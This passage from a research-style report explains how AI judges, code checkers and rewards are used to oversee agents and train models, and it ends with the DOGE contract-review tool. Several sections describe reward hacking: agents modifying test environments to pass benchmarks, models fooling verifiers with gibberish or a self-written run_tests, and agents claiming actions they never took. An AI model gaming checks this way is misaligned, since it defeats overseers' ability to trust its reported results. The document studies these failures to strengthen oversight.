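| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

On the programming problems, the judges without tools did worse than guessing. GPT-4 had written all of the incorrect solutions, and the judges, from the same model family, may have been biased toward its style. Running the programs gave judges evidence that did not depend on style.

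On factual answers, a better prompt improved accuracy almost as much as the tools did. Rewriting GPT-4o's instructions raised its accuracy from 63% to 78%, and adding web search to the better prompt raised it only two more points. A company that compares a judge with tools against a poorly prompted judge could easily overestimate how much the tools help.

Tools didn't always help. On 116 hard maths questions, the detailed prompt without tools beat every version with them. On easy programming tasks, where judges based on GPT-4 models were already more than 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code pipeline introduced errors of its own. A judge that is right 97% of the time will become less accurate if it always follows a code check that is right 90% of the time.

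All of these judges are old by 2026 standards, so the gains may differ in size for newer models. The comparison between an accurate judge and a less accurate check applies to any model.

### Deciding when to run code

A code tool helps only if the judge calls it. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer, for example when the two use different formulas or units. The model first decides whether it needs a tool, and if so, it can call Python or a unit converter.

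The researchers began by having the model imitate about 29,000 examples of successful tool use. Without this stage, it called tools incorrectly and often got stuck in a loop of calls. They then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| | Called a tool | Didn't call a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

In the cases where the model called a tool, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 90.0%. The two figures may cover different cases, since each version of the model chose when to call a tool. On a difficult benchmark, the finished model was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the model it started from and 88.7% for OpenAI's much larger o3. However, the finished model had a reference answer to compare with, which a monitor reading an agent's log usually doesn't have.

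A tool call adds 0.5 to the reward in both rows of the table, so the reward never favours skipping one. That may be fine for scientific calculations, where an unnecessary call does little harm. On chat and safety questions, TIR-Judge's reward was instead cut by 90% if the judge used any code. Neither rule directly trains a judge to identify the individual cases in which a calculation would change its verdict.

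Findeis and colleagues' system makes this decision in a separate step, by asking a model questions such as whether a response would benefit from running code. It skipped the tools at most 2.2% of the time on the tasks they were meant for. On chat and safety comparisons, where the tools weren't expected to help, it used them about a quarter of the time, and accuracy fell by less than two points.

The researchers also read 30 of the system's mistakes. In nine, it chose the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better response was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

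Results from *AgentV-RL* suggest that skipped code checks may be a bigger problem than failed ones. The judge ran no code for at least half of its wrong verdicts, while the median right verdict involved one call. When it ran code, about 88% of calls succeeded whether the verdict was right or wrong. More calls might not have prevented the mistakes, because the judge may have skipped code on problems where the error was in the logic and a calculation wouldn't have revealed it.

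When a company knows in advance which quantities it needs, it can have software compute them every time instead of letting the judge decide whether to compute them. The judge's decision matters mainly for checks that nobody planned.

### Calculations that a judge claims to have done

A judge can also write as if it had done a calculation when it hadn't. Qwen3-8B's count of the letter O gave a subtotal for each phrase, as a careful tally would, but included letters that weren't there. In the counting experiments, another model called its own count a simulation.

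Tool calls are easier to verify, because the software that runs the code can keep its own record. A company can check three things in that record:

- whether a program ran at all
- whether it read the original data or a copy that the judge typed out, since models make mistakes when copying long text
- whether the number in the verdict matches the program's output

Ordinary code can do the first and third checks on every verdict, without asking another model.

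Training can affect this problem too. A training example for a judge with tools is a single text containing the judge's reasoning, its code and the program's output. If the model learns to predict the whole text, it also learns to write plausible outputs itself. TIR-Judge, CoSineVerifier and AgentV-RL all exclude program outputs from what the model learns to predict. Feng and colleagues did so partly to stop their model from merely imitating tool results. This removes one reason for a judge to invent an output, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will use the real one.

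### Adding up separate verdicts

Some totals depend on judgments that no program can make. An overseer can still avoid estimating the total if it judges each part separately and a formula combines the results.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, works this way. In version 3.1, a person or a model makes eight choices from short lists. They cover how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs, whether a user has to do something, whether the damage spreads to other systems, and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each choice has a fixed value. If the damage doesn't spread, the score is:

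impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 if the effect is high. AV is the route of attack (0.85 if over a network), AC is the attack's complexity (0.77 if low), PR is the level of privileges the attacker needs (0.85 if none) and UI is the involvement needed from a user (0.85 if none). If there is no impact, the score is 0.

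Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without an account or a user's help, and all three effects are high. The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87, and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. They add up to 9.76, so the score is 9.8. Changing the verdicts changes the score as follows:

| Change to the verdicts | Score | Severity band |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.8 | Critical |
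| The flaw doesn't affect availability | 9.1 | Critical |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account | 8.8 | High |
| A user has to click on something | 8.8 | High |
| The attacker needs local access | 8.4 | High |
| The attacker needs an account and a user has to click | 8.0 | High |

The formula prevents arithmetic mistakes, and the judge can't default to a round number it often uses because it doesn't choose the final score. A reviewer who disagrees with one verdict can change it and recalculate, which isn't possible when the judge only writes a score such as 9.1.

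The score is still only as accurate as the verdicts. If a judge overlooks that the attacker needs an account, the formula gives 9.8 instead of 8.8, and a company that fixes critical flaws first would fix this one sooner than it should. If the judge also overlooks that a user has to click, the score is 1.8 points too high. A judge that gets each of the eight verdicts right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eight right only 66% of the time.

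A correct total doesn't prove that the verdicts are correct, either. A flaw that requires an account and one that requires a click both score 8.8, so a judge that confuses the two would still report the right score. Comparing individual verdicts is therefore a better way to test a judge on CVSS than comparing final scores.

Any consistent bias in the verdicts also carries over into the total. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had models write research proposals under fixed constraints, such as a budget. People and an AI judge then assessed the same 486 constraints. People found that 61 had been stretched or broken, and the judge found 26, so a program that added up the judge's verdicts correctly would still report fewer than half as many problems as people did. People rated 27 of the 61 as clearly broken, and the judge rated none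 that way.

The formula used to combine verdicts can also change how models rank. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 instructions at a time and used code to check whether they followed each one. With eight instructions, the models followed each instruction 41% of the time on average, but they followed all eight in only 5.7% of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third by the share of responses that followed every instruction and eleventh by the share of individual instructions followed, based on the same verdicts.

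A company that reports how well its agents follow the rules faces the same choice. Averaging suits rules that each prevent a little harm, while requiring every check to pass suits rules that are all essential. CVSS also contains choices of this kind. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula above with a lookup table based on experts' rankings, so a flaw's score can differ between versions even if the flaw itself hasn't changed.

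### Checkers that measure the wrong thing

Code gives the same answer every time, but the answer is only useful if the code tests the right property. Vasileva noticed that a checker that counts the numbers in a text would also count the "1." and "2." at the start of list items, so its count would be exact but include numbers nobody meant to count. The benchmark avoids this by never combining an instruction about how many numbers to include with an instruction to write a numbered list.

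Vasileva found other gaps only by auditing the responses that had passed. One instruction asked for code blocks, and the checker looked only for the markers that open and close a block. The blocks were empty in 82.4% of the responses that passed, and in all of those from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The models' overall pass rate on this instruction was 67%, but it would have been about 12% if empty blocks had counted as failures.

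Another instruction required sentence lengths that form the same sequence forwards and backwards. In 19.4% of passing responses, the model had copied its sentences in reverse. The share was 83.3% for Llama 3.1 405B and at most 8% for the Claude models, so this gap in the checker also distorted comparisons between models. Vasileva argues that these gaps don't change the benchmark's main findings, because no single instruction determines them. That argument wouldn't apply to a company that relied on only one of these checkers.

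Vasileva also gave the models 444 sets of instructions that no response could satisfy, and none passed. This is a good test for one kind of error, but it couldn't have exposed the empty code blocks, which satisfied the rule as written.

Software tests have similar problems. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real software problems and tests check whether the fixes work. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% because the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI then published a filtered set of 500 tasks, but a later audit found that the tests for 26 of them still accepted wrong fixes.

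According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the original reviewers also flagged 38.3% of tasks because the problem statement was too vague. Tests for these tasks may require something the agent had no way of knowing. A perfectly consistent checker will then fail a reasonable solution every time.

Agents can also exploit the checker itself. One exploit described in *Veritas* scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify. In an early version of one task in *Multi-step SWE*, a program could pass 62 of 133 test cases by reading the expected outputs from a file. The developers fixed this by making the file unreadable to the program under test. An overseer's checkers should likewise run where the monitored agent can't change them.

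Most of the errors researchers find are rejections of correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its checkers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers first blamed the model in all but one case. This suggests that people trust a checker's result more readily than they should.

The true balance may be less lopsided than 24 to 2, because people have a reason to investigate a surprising failure but may never notice a false pass, which looks like success. False passes are usually worse for an overseer, since they mean missed violations.

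A checker that once worked can also become wrong later. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, updated its checkers to match the latest version of another benchmark's code. After the update, the reference answers to three tasks failed their own checks. *ComplexIF* kept those tasks and counted them as failures for every model. Running known good and bad examples through a checker after each update would reveal such changes quickly.

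### Checks that cover only part of a requirement

Even a checker without bugs may test only part of what people care about. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) includes a checker for the short reports that coding agents write when they hand over their work. It enforces rules such as a 180-word limit and a fixed order of bullet points. In 133 tests, it accepted all 30 valid reports, rejected all 93 invalid ones and returned "unresolved" for the ten with missing evidence. But it doesn't check whether the reports are true, so an agent could claim to have fixed a bug that is still there and have its report accepted.

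Programs covered only 104 of the 234 constraints in Kruthof's research briefs, or 44%. On those constraints, the programs and an AI judge agreed 96.3% of the time, which sounds like strong support for both. But nearly all of the constraints were satisfied, so two checkers that flagged a few at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

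The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here it was only 0.16, which means that chance alone would have produced about 95.6% agreement. If the programs and the judge flagged equally many constraints, each flagged about 2%, so nearly all their agreement was on constraints that neither flagged. In that case, fewer than one in five of the constraints flagged by one was also flagged by the other.

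A model can cover more requirements by writing a new checker for each task. *Veritas* tests this approach with one model, GLM-5.2, in eight software setups. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, agreement with carefully vetted official verdicts ranged from a κ of 0.16 to 0.79 across the setups. On a set of difficult command-line tasks, the best setup reached only 0.47. When the model did produce a working checker, most of the mistakes were again rejections of correct work.

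These low figures partly reflect how hard it is to state everything a task requires. A request for a refund may mention only the refund, but company policy also requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation first and report back afterwards. A checker based on the request alone would miss two of the three requirements. The best setup could look up such rules in a library.

It also followed a rule about evidence that would be useful for many overseers. If a database can show whether something happened, the checker has to use the database rather than the agent's messages, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. If the available evidence can't show whether a requirement was met, the checker has to declare the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a substitute test.

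A total should show how many requirements went unchecked. If programs cover 104 of 234 constraints and find no problems, reporting "no violations" would be misleading. Reporting "104 passed and 130 unchecked" is just as exact and lets a reviewer see where to look next.

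## Training experiments with approximate and exact rewards

A reviewer can question a score that looks wrong in a judge's report, but nobody reads the individual scores during training. A program uses each score to adjust the model slightly, so a mistake in the reward can have a lasting effect on the model's behavior.

### What a reward model's number means

Many reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or a judge has marked the better one. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that:

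P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answer A has a reward of 3 and answer B has a reward of 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 88%. Rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same 88%, because only the difference matters. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a reward of 0 doesn't mark the line between good and bad answers. The zero point can also differ from one prompt to the next, because both answers in a pair share a prompt.

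Reward differences reflect how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. Suppose an agent spent $512, and three answers give the total as $512, $513 and $5,120. If people choose the correct answer over either wrong one 99% of the time, both wrong answers get a reward about 4.6 below the correct one (ln 99 ≈ 4.6), even though one is off by $1 and the other by $4,608. The rewards would separate the two wrong answers only if people also compared them with each other.

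Other reward models estimate the probability that an answer is correct. These estimates have a fixed meaning, and developers can check them against known answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested such models on maths problems. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem, altered the problem but not the solutions, and measured how much the rewards changed. Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones changed the rewards most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while deleting the whole problem changed them least.

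The large shifts are partly appropriate, since a correct solution usually becomes wrong when the numbers in the problem change. The small effect of deleting the problem is more worrying. When a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters picked the best of 16 solutions, its picks were right 66.5% of the time on average with the problem and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% without any selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly check whether a solution is consistent, both internally and with the problem if there is one. A solution that misreads the problem but is otherwise coherent could therefore get a high reward.

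The test provides little evidence of how precisely a reward model distinguishes numbers. Random replacements can be far from the original numbers, so a model could react strongly to them and still miss a total that is off by one.

### Ties and noise within a group

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

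advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards within the group. The zero point and unit of the reward cancel out, so the arbitrary scale of a Bradley–Terry reward does no harm here.

If a judge gives all eight answers in a group a score of 8, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, even if some answers were clearly better than others.

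If the eight answers are equally good but the judge gives one a 9 and the others an 8, the average is 8.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354. The answer that got the 9 then has an advantage of 2.47, and the others have −0.35. Training moves the model toward whatever was different about that answer. A score of 8.1 or 10 would have produced the same advantages, because the standard deviation is proportional to the gap. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so a small gap has a small effect.

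Random noise slows learning but mostly averages out over many groups, unlike a consistent bias. If the judge tends to give the extra point to longer answers, the model learns to write longer answers.

This makes it hard to predict whether finer scores are better for training. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends rewards that keep partial credit and differ whenever the answers differ in quality. But a finer scale turns more of the judge's noise into full-sized advantages. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reached higher training rewards sooner with continuous scores than with whole-number ones. This is weak evidence of a better model, because the rewards came from the same judge the model was trained to satisfy. The 66 models trained on judge-selected data, described earlier, showed no detectable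 difference between scoring formats, but that experiment didn't compare rewards within groups.

### Agents trained with a judge, with code and with both

Agent World Model allows a direct comparison of approximate and exact rewards for agents. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 1,000 simulated apps, such as shops and booking services, each with its own database. They trained agents on 526 of these apps, with 16 attempts at each task, and compared three ways of rewarding an attempt:

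- **Judge only:** a language model reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent completed the task.
- **Code only:** a program compares the database before and after the attempt, checks the final answer, and gives 1 or 0.
- **Combined:** the program runs every time, and GPT-5 reads its findings along with the record. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and anything else 0.

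They then tested the agents on three benchmarks that the training hadn't used. BFCLv3 tests whether models call tools correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Model size | Before training | Judge only | Code only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
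| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.7 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

The combined reward was best or tied for best in all nine rows. The exact check wasn't clearly better than the judge when each was used alone. The exact check scored higher in three rows and the judge in six, some by very little (one task is worth about 0.6 points on MCP-Universe). On τ²-bench, the largest model got worse when trained with either one alone.

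Two of the published cases show how the methods fail. In one, the agent had to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after the attempt. Code that expected a change would have marked this as a failure, but the record showed that the agent had succeeded. In the other, a misleading error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the wrong event. Each call appeared to work, so a judge reading only the record could have accepted the result, but the code showed that the right event hadn't changed.

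Combining the evidence may not explain the whole gain. The code-only reward gave no partial credit, so all attempts at a task tied whenever none fully succeeded. With the combined reward, one partly completed attempt among 15 failures would break the tie by scoring 0.1, and GRPO would give it the same advantage as if it had fully succeeded.

Wang and colleagues also measured how stable the combined judge was. Three models, given the code's findings, each judged 100 attempts five times. The reward flip rate is the share of attempts on which at least one of the five verdicts ("completed" or not) differed from the majority. It was 9.2% for GPT-5.1, 18.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Qwen3.5-122B.

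If training uses one verdict per attempt, pairwise agreement is a more relevant measure. Two GPT-5.1 verdicts on the same attempt agreed 95.5% of the time. If disagreements were independent, judging a group of 16 attempts again would change at least one reward about 52% of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁶). The disagreements probably cluster in a few borderline attempts, which would lower that figure. High agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

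### Rules and judges in maths training

Maths problems with known answers seem like an easy case for exact rewards. A rule-based verifier compares the model's final answer with the reference answer using handwritten rules, while a model-based verifier uses a judge model to decide whether the two match.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based checkers were correct. But the checkers also rejected about 14% of correct answers, and 22% on one difficult dataset. They can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. The problem was worse for stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

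The researchers therefore added a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that checked only the answers the rules had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward. Its average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the rules and the judge. Training took about a quarter longer with the judge, but the rules-only version still scored lower when given more compute.

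Next, they trained the judge to check answers. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Although it was more accurate on both measures, it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the model it was rewarding began to get answers accepted by writing a single character such as "{" or a long run of gibberish. The model's rewards rose sharply while fewer and fewer of its answers were correct according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent check. Its best average on the maths tests was 55.6%, hardly better than with the rules alone.

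A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore doesn't predict how reliable it will be in training, because training rewards the model for finding unusual answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The untrained judge was also vulnerable, accepting 24% of the empty-symbol answers in a separate test, but the model never found this weakness during training. The researchers suspect that a stronger model would have found it.

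Tricks of this kind almost never fooled one judge, xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. When it supplied the training reward, that reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning creates more ways for an answer to affect the verdict. Reasoning before a verdict made several judges more accurate in earlier experiments, so there may be a trade-off between accuracy on honest answers and resistance to manipulation.

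The two kinds of mistake also have different effects within a group, and on a hard problem a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection. If only one of 16 answers is correct and a rule rejects it, all 16 get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. If all 16 are wrong and a judge accepts one, that answer gets the largest possible advantage, and training moves the model toward it.

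Judges tend to make the worse mistake, which is accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a standard set of maths problems. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Rules are safer when they recognise nearly all correct answers, but they may miss too many when answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most then.

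### Adding up a rubric or giving one overall score

For medical advice or an essay, there may be no reference answer to match. Developers often use a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria that a judge can check one at a time. A formula then adds up the verdicts:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The arithmetic is exact, and anyone can see which criteria an answer failed. Alternatively, the judge can see the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which is an estimate.

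Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Another model had written a rubric for each prompt, typically with 7 to 20 criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. These are the results on a set of health questions (HealthBench) and a set of hard science questions (GPQA Diamond):

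| Reward | Health score | Science accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| One score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Rubric added up by formula | 25.6–29.8% | 33.3–30.3% |
| One score, with the rubric | 31.1–31.9% | 38.6–36.6% |

(The rubric rows give results for rubrics written by o3-mini and then by GPT-4o.)

The formula did worse than the single score both times on both tests. In science it also did worse than a judge with no rubric, although the science results varied by several points between runs. Gunjal and colleagues think a judge can adjust the balance between criteria to suit each prompt, which fixed weights can't do. Unlike the single score, the formula also needs the judge to give a separate verdict on every criterion.

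*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of the addition by keeping the wording of every criterion the same and changing only how the verdicts are converted into a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and scored its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how many detailed rubric criteria the answers meet, which is close to what the training rewarded. Appropriateness measures whether they meet criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

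| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half, because points for easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for the essential criterion of telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of eight optional criteria. An answer that mentions the ambulance and meets two optional criteria would get 7/13 (0.54), which is less than the 8/13 (0.62) for an answer that leaves out the ambulance but meets all eight optional criteria.

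The researchers found this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scoring them again. Naming an extra item from the rubric without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as an ordinary rewording could change it. After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question. A version trained with a tighter length limit had nearly the same appropriateness (27.1), so length wasn't the root cause.

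The last row of the table also uses a formula, which multiplies the verdicts within each group, so failing one criterion loses all of that group's points. This formula did almost as well as the overall score. The problem is therefore adding verdicts that shouldn't compensate for one another, rather than using a formula. CVSS, the security score described earlier, also multiplies some of its terms.

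However, strict rules produce ties. When the researchers turned a rubric into a single all-or-nothing test, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards. Each group had eight answers, so a 5% chance of passing per answer would produce about this many ties (0.95⁸ ≈ 66%).

None of the three rewards in the table kept appropriateness at its original level. A model trained to imitate example answers from the same dataset scored 66.3, above the untrained model. Another AI model, not physicians, scored both measures. The weighted sum also lowered appropriateness in science and general dialogue, but raised it by 16 points in writing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had already reported that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model while judges without one preferred the original, and attributed this to rubrics that leave out important failures. Both explanations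 can be true, since no method of combining verdicts can penalise a failure that no criterion mentions.

### Where to spend a limited number of strong checks

Developers often have a better check than the one they train with, but don't have the resources to run it on every answer. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing which answers should get the better check.

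An answer counts as a hack if it passes the weak check without solving the task. In one of the two test settings, the model writes programs, and the weak check runs a function called run_tests. The model can pass by writing its own version of that function. The strong check is the problem's real test suite.

The rule relies on the way GRPO compares answers. In a group of K answers, of which k pass the weak check and the rest get the same lower reward, each passing answer has this advantage:

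advantage = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k))

With 16 answers, a passing answer's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if 15 pass. A hack therefore changes the model most when few other answers pass. Li and colleagues run the strong check on whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. A program can count the passes with almost no compute.

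The penalty for a hack matters as much as the choice of groups. In the programming tasks, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains four hacks and twelve ordinary failures. Lowering the hacks to 0.5 makes all the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. The researchers instead give each hack −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. This exactly reverses the advantages, so training makes the hack less likely.

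One experiment started with a model that was already hacking in 24% of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps, with enough strong checks for a third of the passing answers. Without strong checks, hacks rose to 53% of answers in the last ten steps. Checking groups in random order left hacks at 36% to 52% across three runs. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first brought hacks close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. It also used about half as many strong checks as the random order, because the number of checks allowed was a share of the passing answers, and fewer answers passed once hacks became rare.

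With the milder penalty, which lowered the reward for hacks only to 0.5, checking the groups with the fewest passes left hacks at 46%, no better than checking random groups. Hacks also stayed at 40% or more when the strong check covered only 10% of passing answers, but covering 20% was enough to remove them.

Removing the hacks didn't noticeably improve the model's programming on new problems. In the other setting, an arithmetic puzzle, the method produced about the same accuracy as checking every passing answer, while using 28% as many strong checks.

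A company could try the same approach with a judge's quick estimate as the weak check and an exact count as the strong one. It would have to adapt the rule, because the weak checks in these experiments only passed or failed an answer. The experiments used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and short training runs, so hacks might return later. The strong check was also assumed to be reliable. If it has a blind spot, training can push the model toward answers that exploit it.

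## Deployed systems and the totals they report

In February 2025, an executive order gave US government agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. He wrote a tool that used language models to pick out contracts that could be cancelled by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. ProPublica, which obtained the code and some of the results, reported that the tool had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

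The tool checked contracts rather than an AI agent's work, but its job was much like an overseer's. It read long records and reported figures and a verdict for each one.

### How the tool got the values wrong

The tool processed each contract in two passes. According to the prompt printed in ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the model first had to extract ten facts, including the contract number and the "Total Contract Value (in USD)", and write "Not found" for any it couldn't find. In the second pass, it had to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words.

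A contract's value is recorded, so nobody needed to estimate it, but the model had no procedure that guaranteed the right figure. Sometimes it had an outdated version of the contract, which gave a much larger amount. At other times it copied an unrelated number from the page. A contract can contain several dollar amounts, and the prompt didn't explain how to choose between them.

A program that counted repeated values would have exposed the problem, because 1,100 contracts are very unlikely to be worth exactly the same amount. Adding up the values would have hidden it. At $34 million each, the contracts come to $37.4 billion. If they had all been worth $35,000, the correct total would have been $38.5 million.

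The prompt already included a request for the contract number, so ordinary code could have used that number to retrieve the exact value from USAspending, a public database of federal spending. Experts told ProPublica that the correct information was readily available from such databases.

Even a lookup needs rules about which record to use. Fortune (2025) searched the Federal Procurement Data System, the official record of federal contracts, for one immigration contract and found several filings. The original filing from 2022 listed the total value as $8 billion, and an update from January 2025 listed it as $8 million. Code that took the first filing would have been wrong by a factor of 1,000. Comparing the $8 billion figure with the agency's annual budget of about $9 billion would have revealed the error.

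### What the tool's author said, and what remains unclear

Lavingia acknowledged the flaws and blamed a lack of time and the older models available through the VA. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica. Lavingia also said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that people reviewed every contract before the VA cancelled it. The VA said its staff reviewed contracts several times before making a decision.

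It is unclear how much the tool affected cancellations. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed in June 2025 that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The tool may not have been the reason, because the VA was already cancelling contracts before Lavingia wrote it on 18 March. Two senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) that the VA had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March.

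The wrong values may also have mattered less than their size suggests. The second pass gave the model the contract's text again, not the value from the first pass, and the criteria were almost entirely about the type of service. So a false value of $34 million shouldn't have made the model more likely to flag a contract. It could still have influenced the people who read the list, for example if they looked at the most expensive contracts first.

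The verdicts also had problems. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model answered "Not found" to every question in the first pass but still labeled the contract munchable. A simple rule in the code could have helped by sending any contract for which the first pass found nothing to a person instead of asking the model for a verdict.

The VA's inspector general later examined the wider effort to cancel contracts. Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, reports that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions in the review. The other 1,775 were reinstated or never terminated, so officials may have considered many of them and decided to keep them. But the inspector general found that the reviews were rushed, though they generally met the requirements for ending contracts, according to Heckman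 (2026) in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*.

The terminated contracts were worth about $1.1 billion, but the VA had initially reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). The AI tool did not necessarily produce the larger figure. The senators had also complained that a list of cancelled contracts the VA gave Congress was full of errors, so the VA's records may have had several sources of error.

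### How false alarms inflate a total

A total can be wrong because of an addition error that any spreadsheet could catch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found an example unrelated to AI on a DOGE web page. The page claimed savings of $113 million from 264 cancelled leases, but its entries added up to $53.5 million, according to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026).

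Mistaken verdicts carry over into the total even when the addition is right, but if the error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them. Suppose a judge checks a large number of cases, and a program reports the share it flags, p. The true share of violations, or prevalence, is θ. Two rates describe the judge's mistakes:

- Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real violations that the judge flags.
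- Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − Sp.

The flagged cases consist of the violations that the judge catches and the harmless cases it flags by mistake:

p = Se · θ + (1 − Sp) · (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

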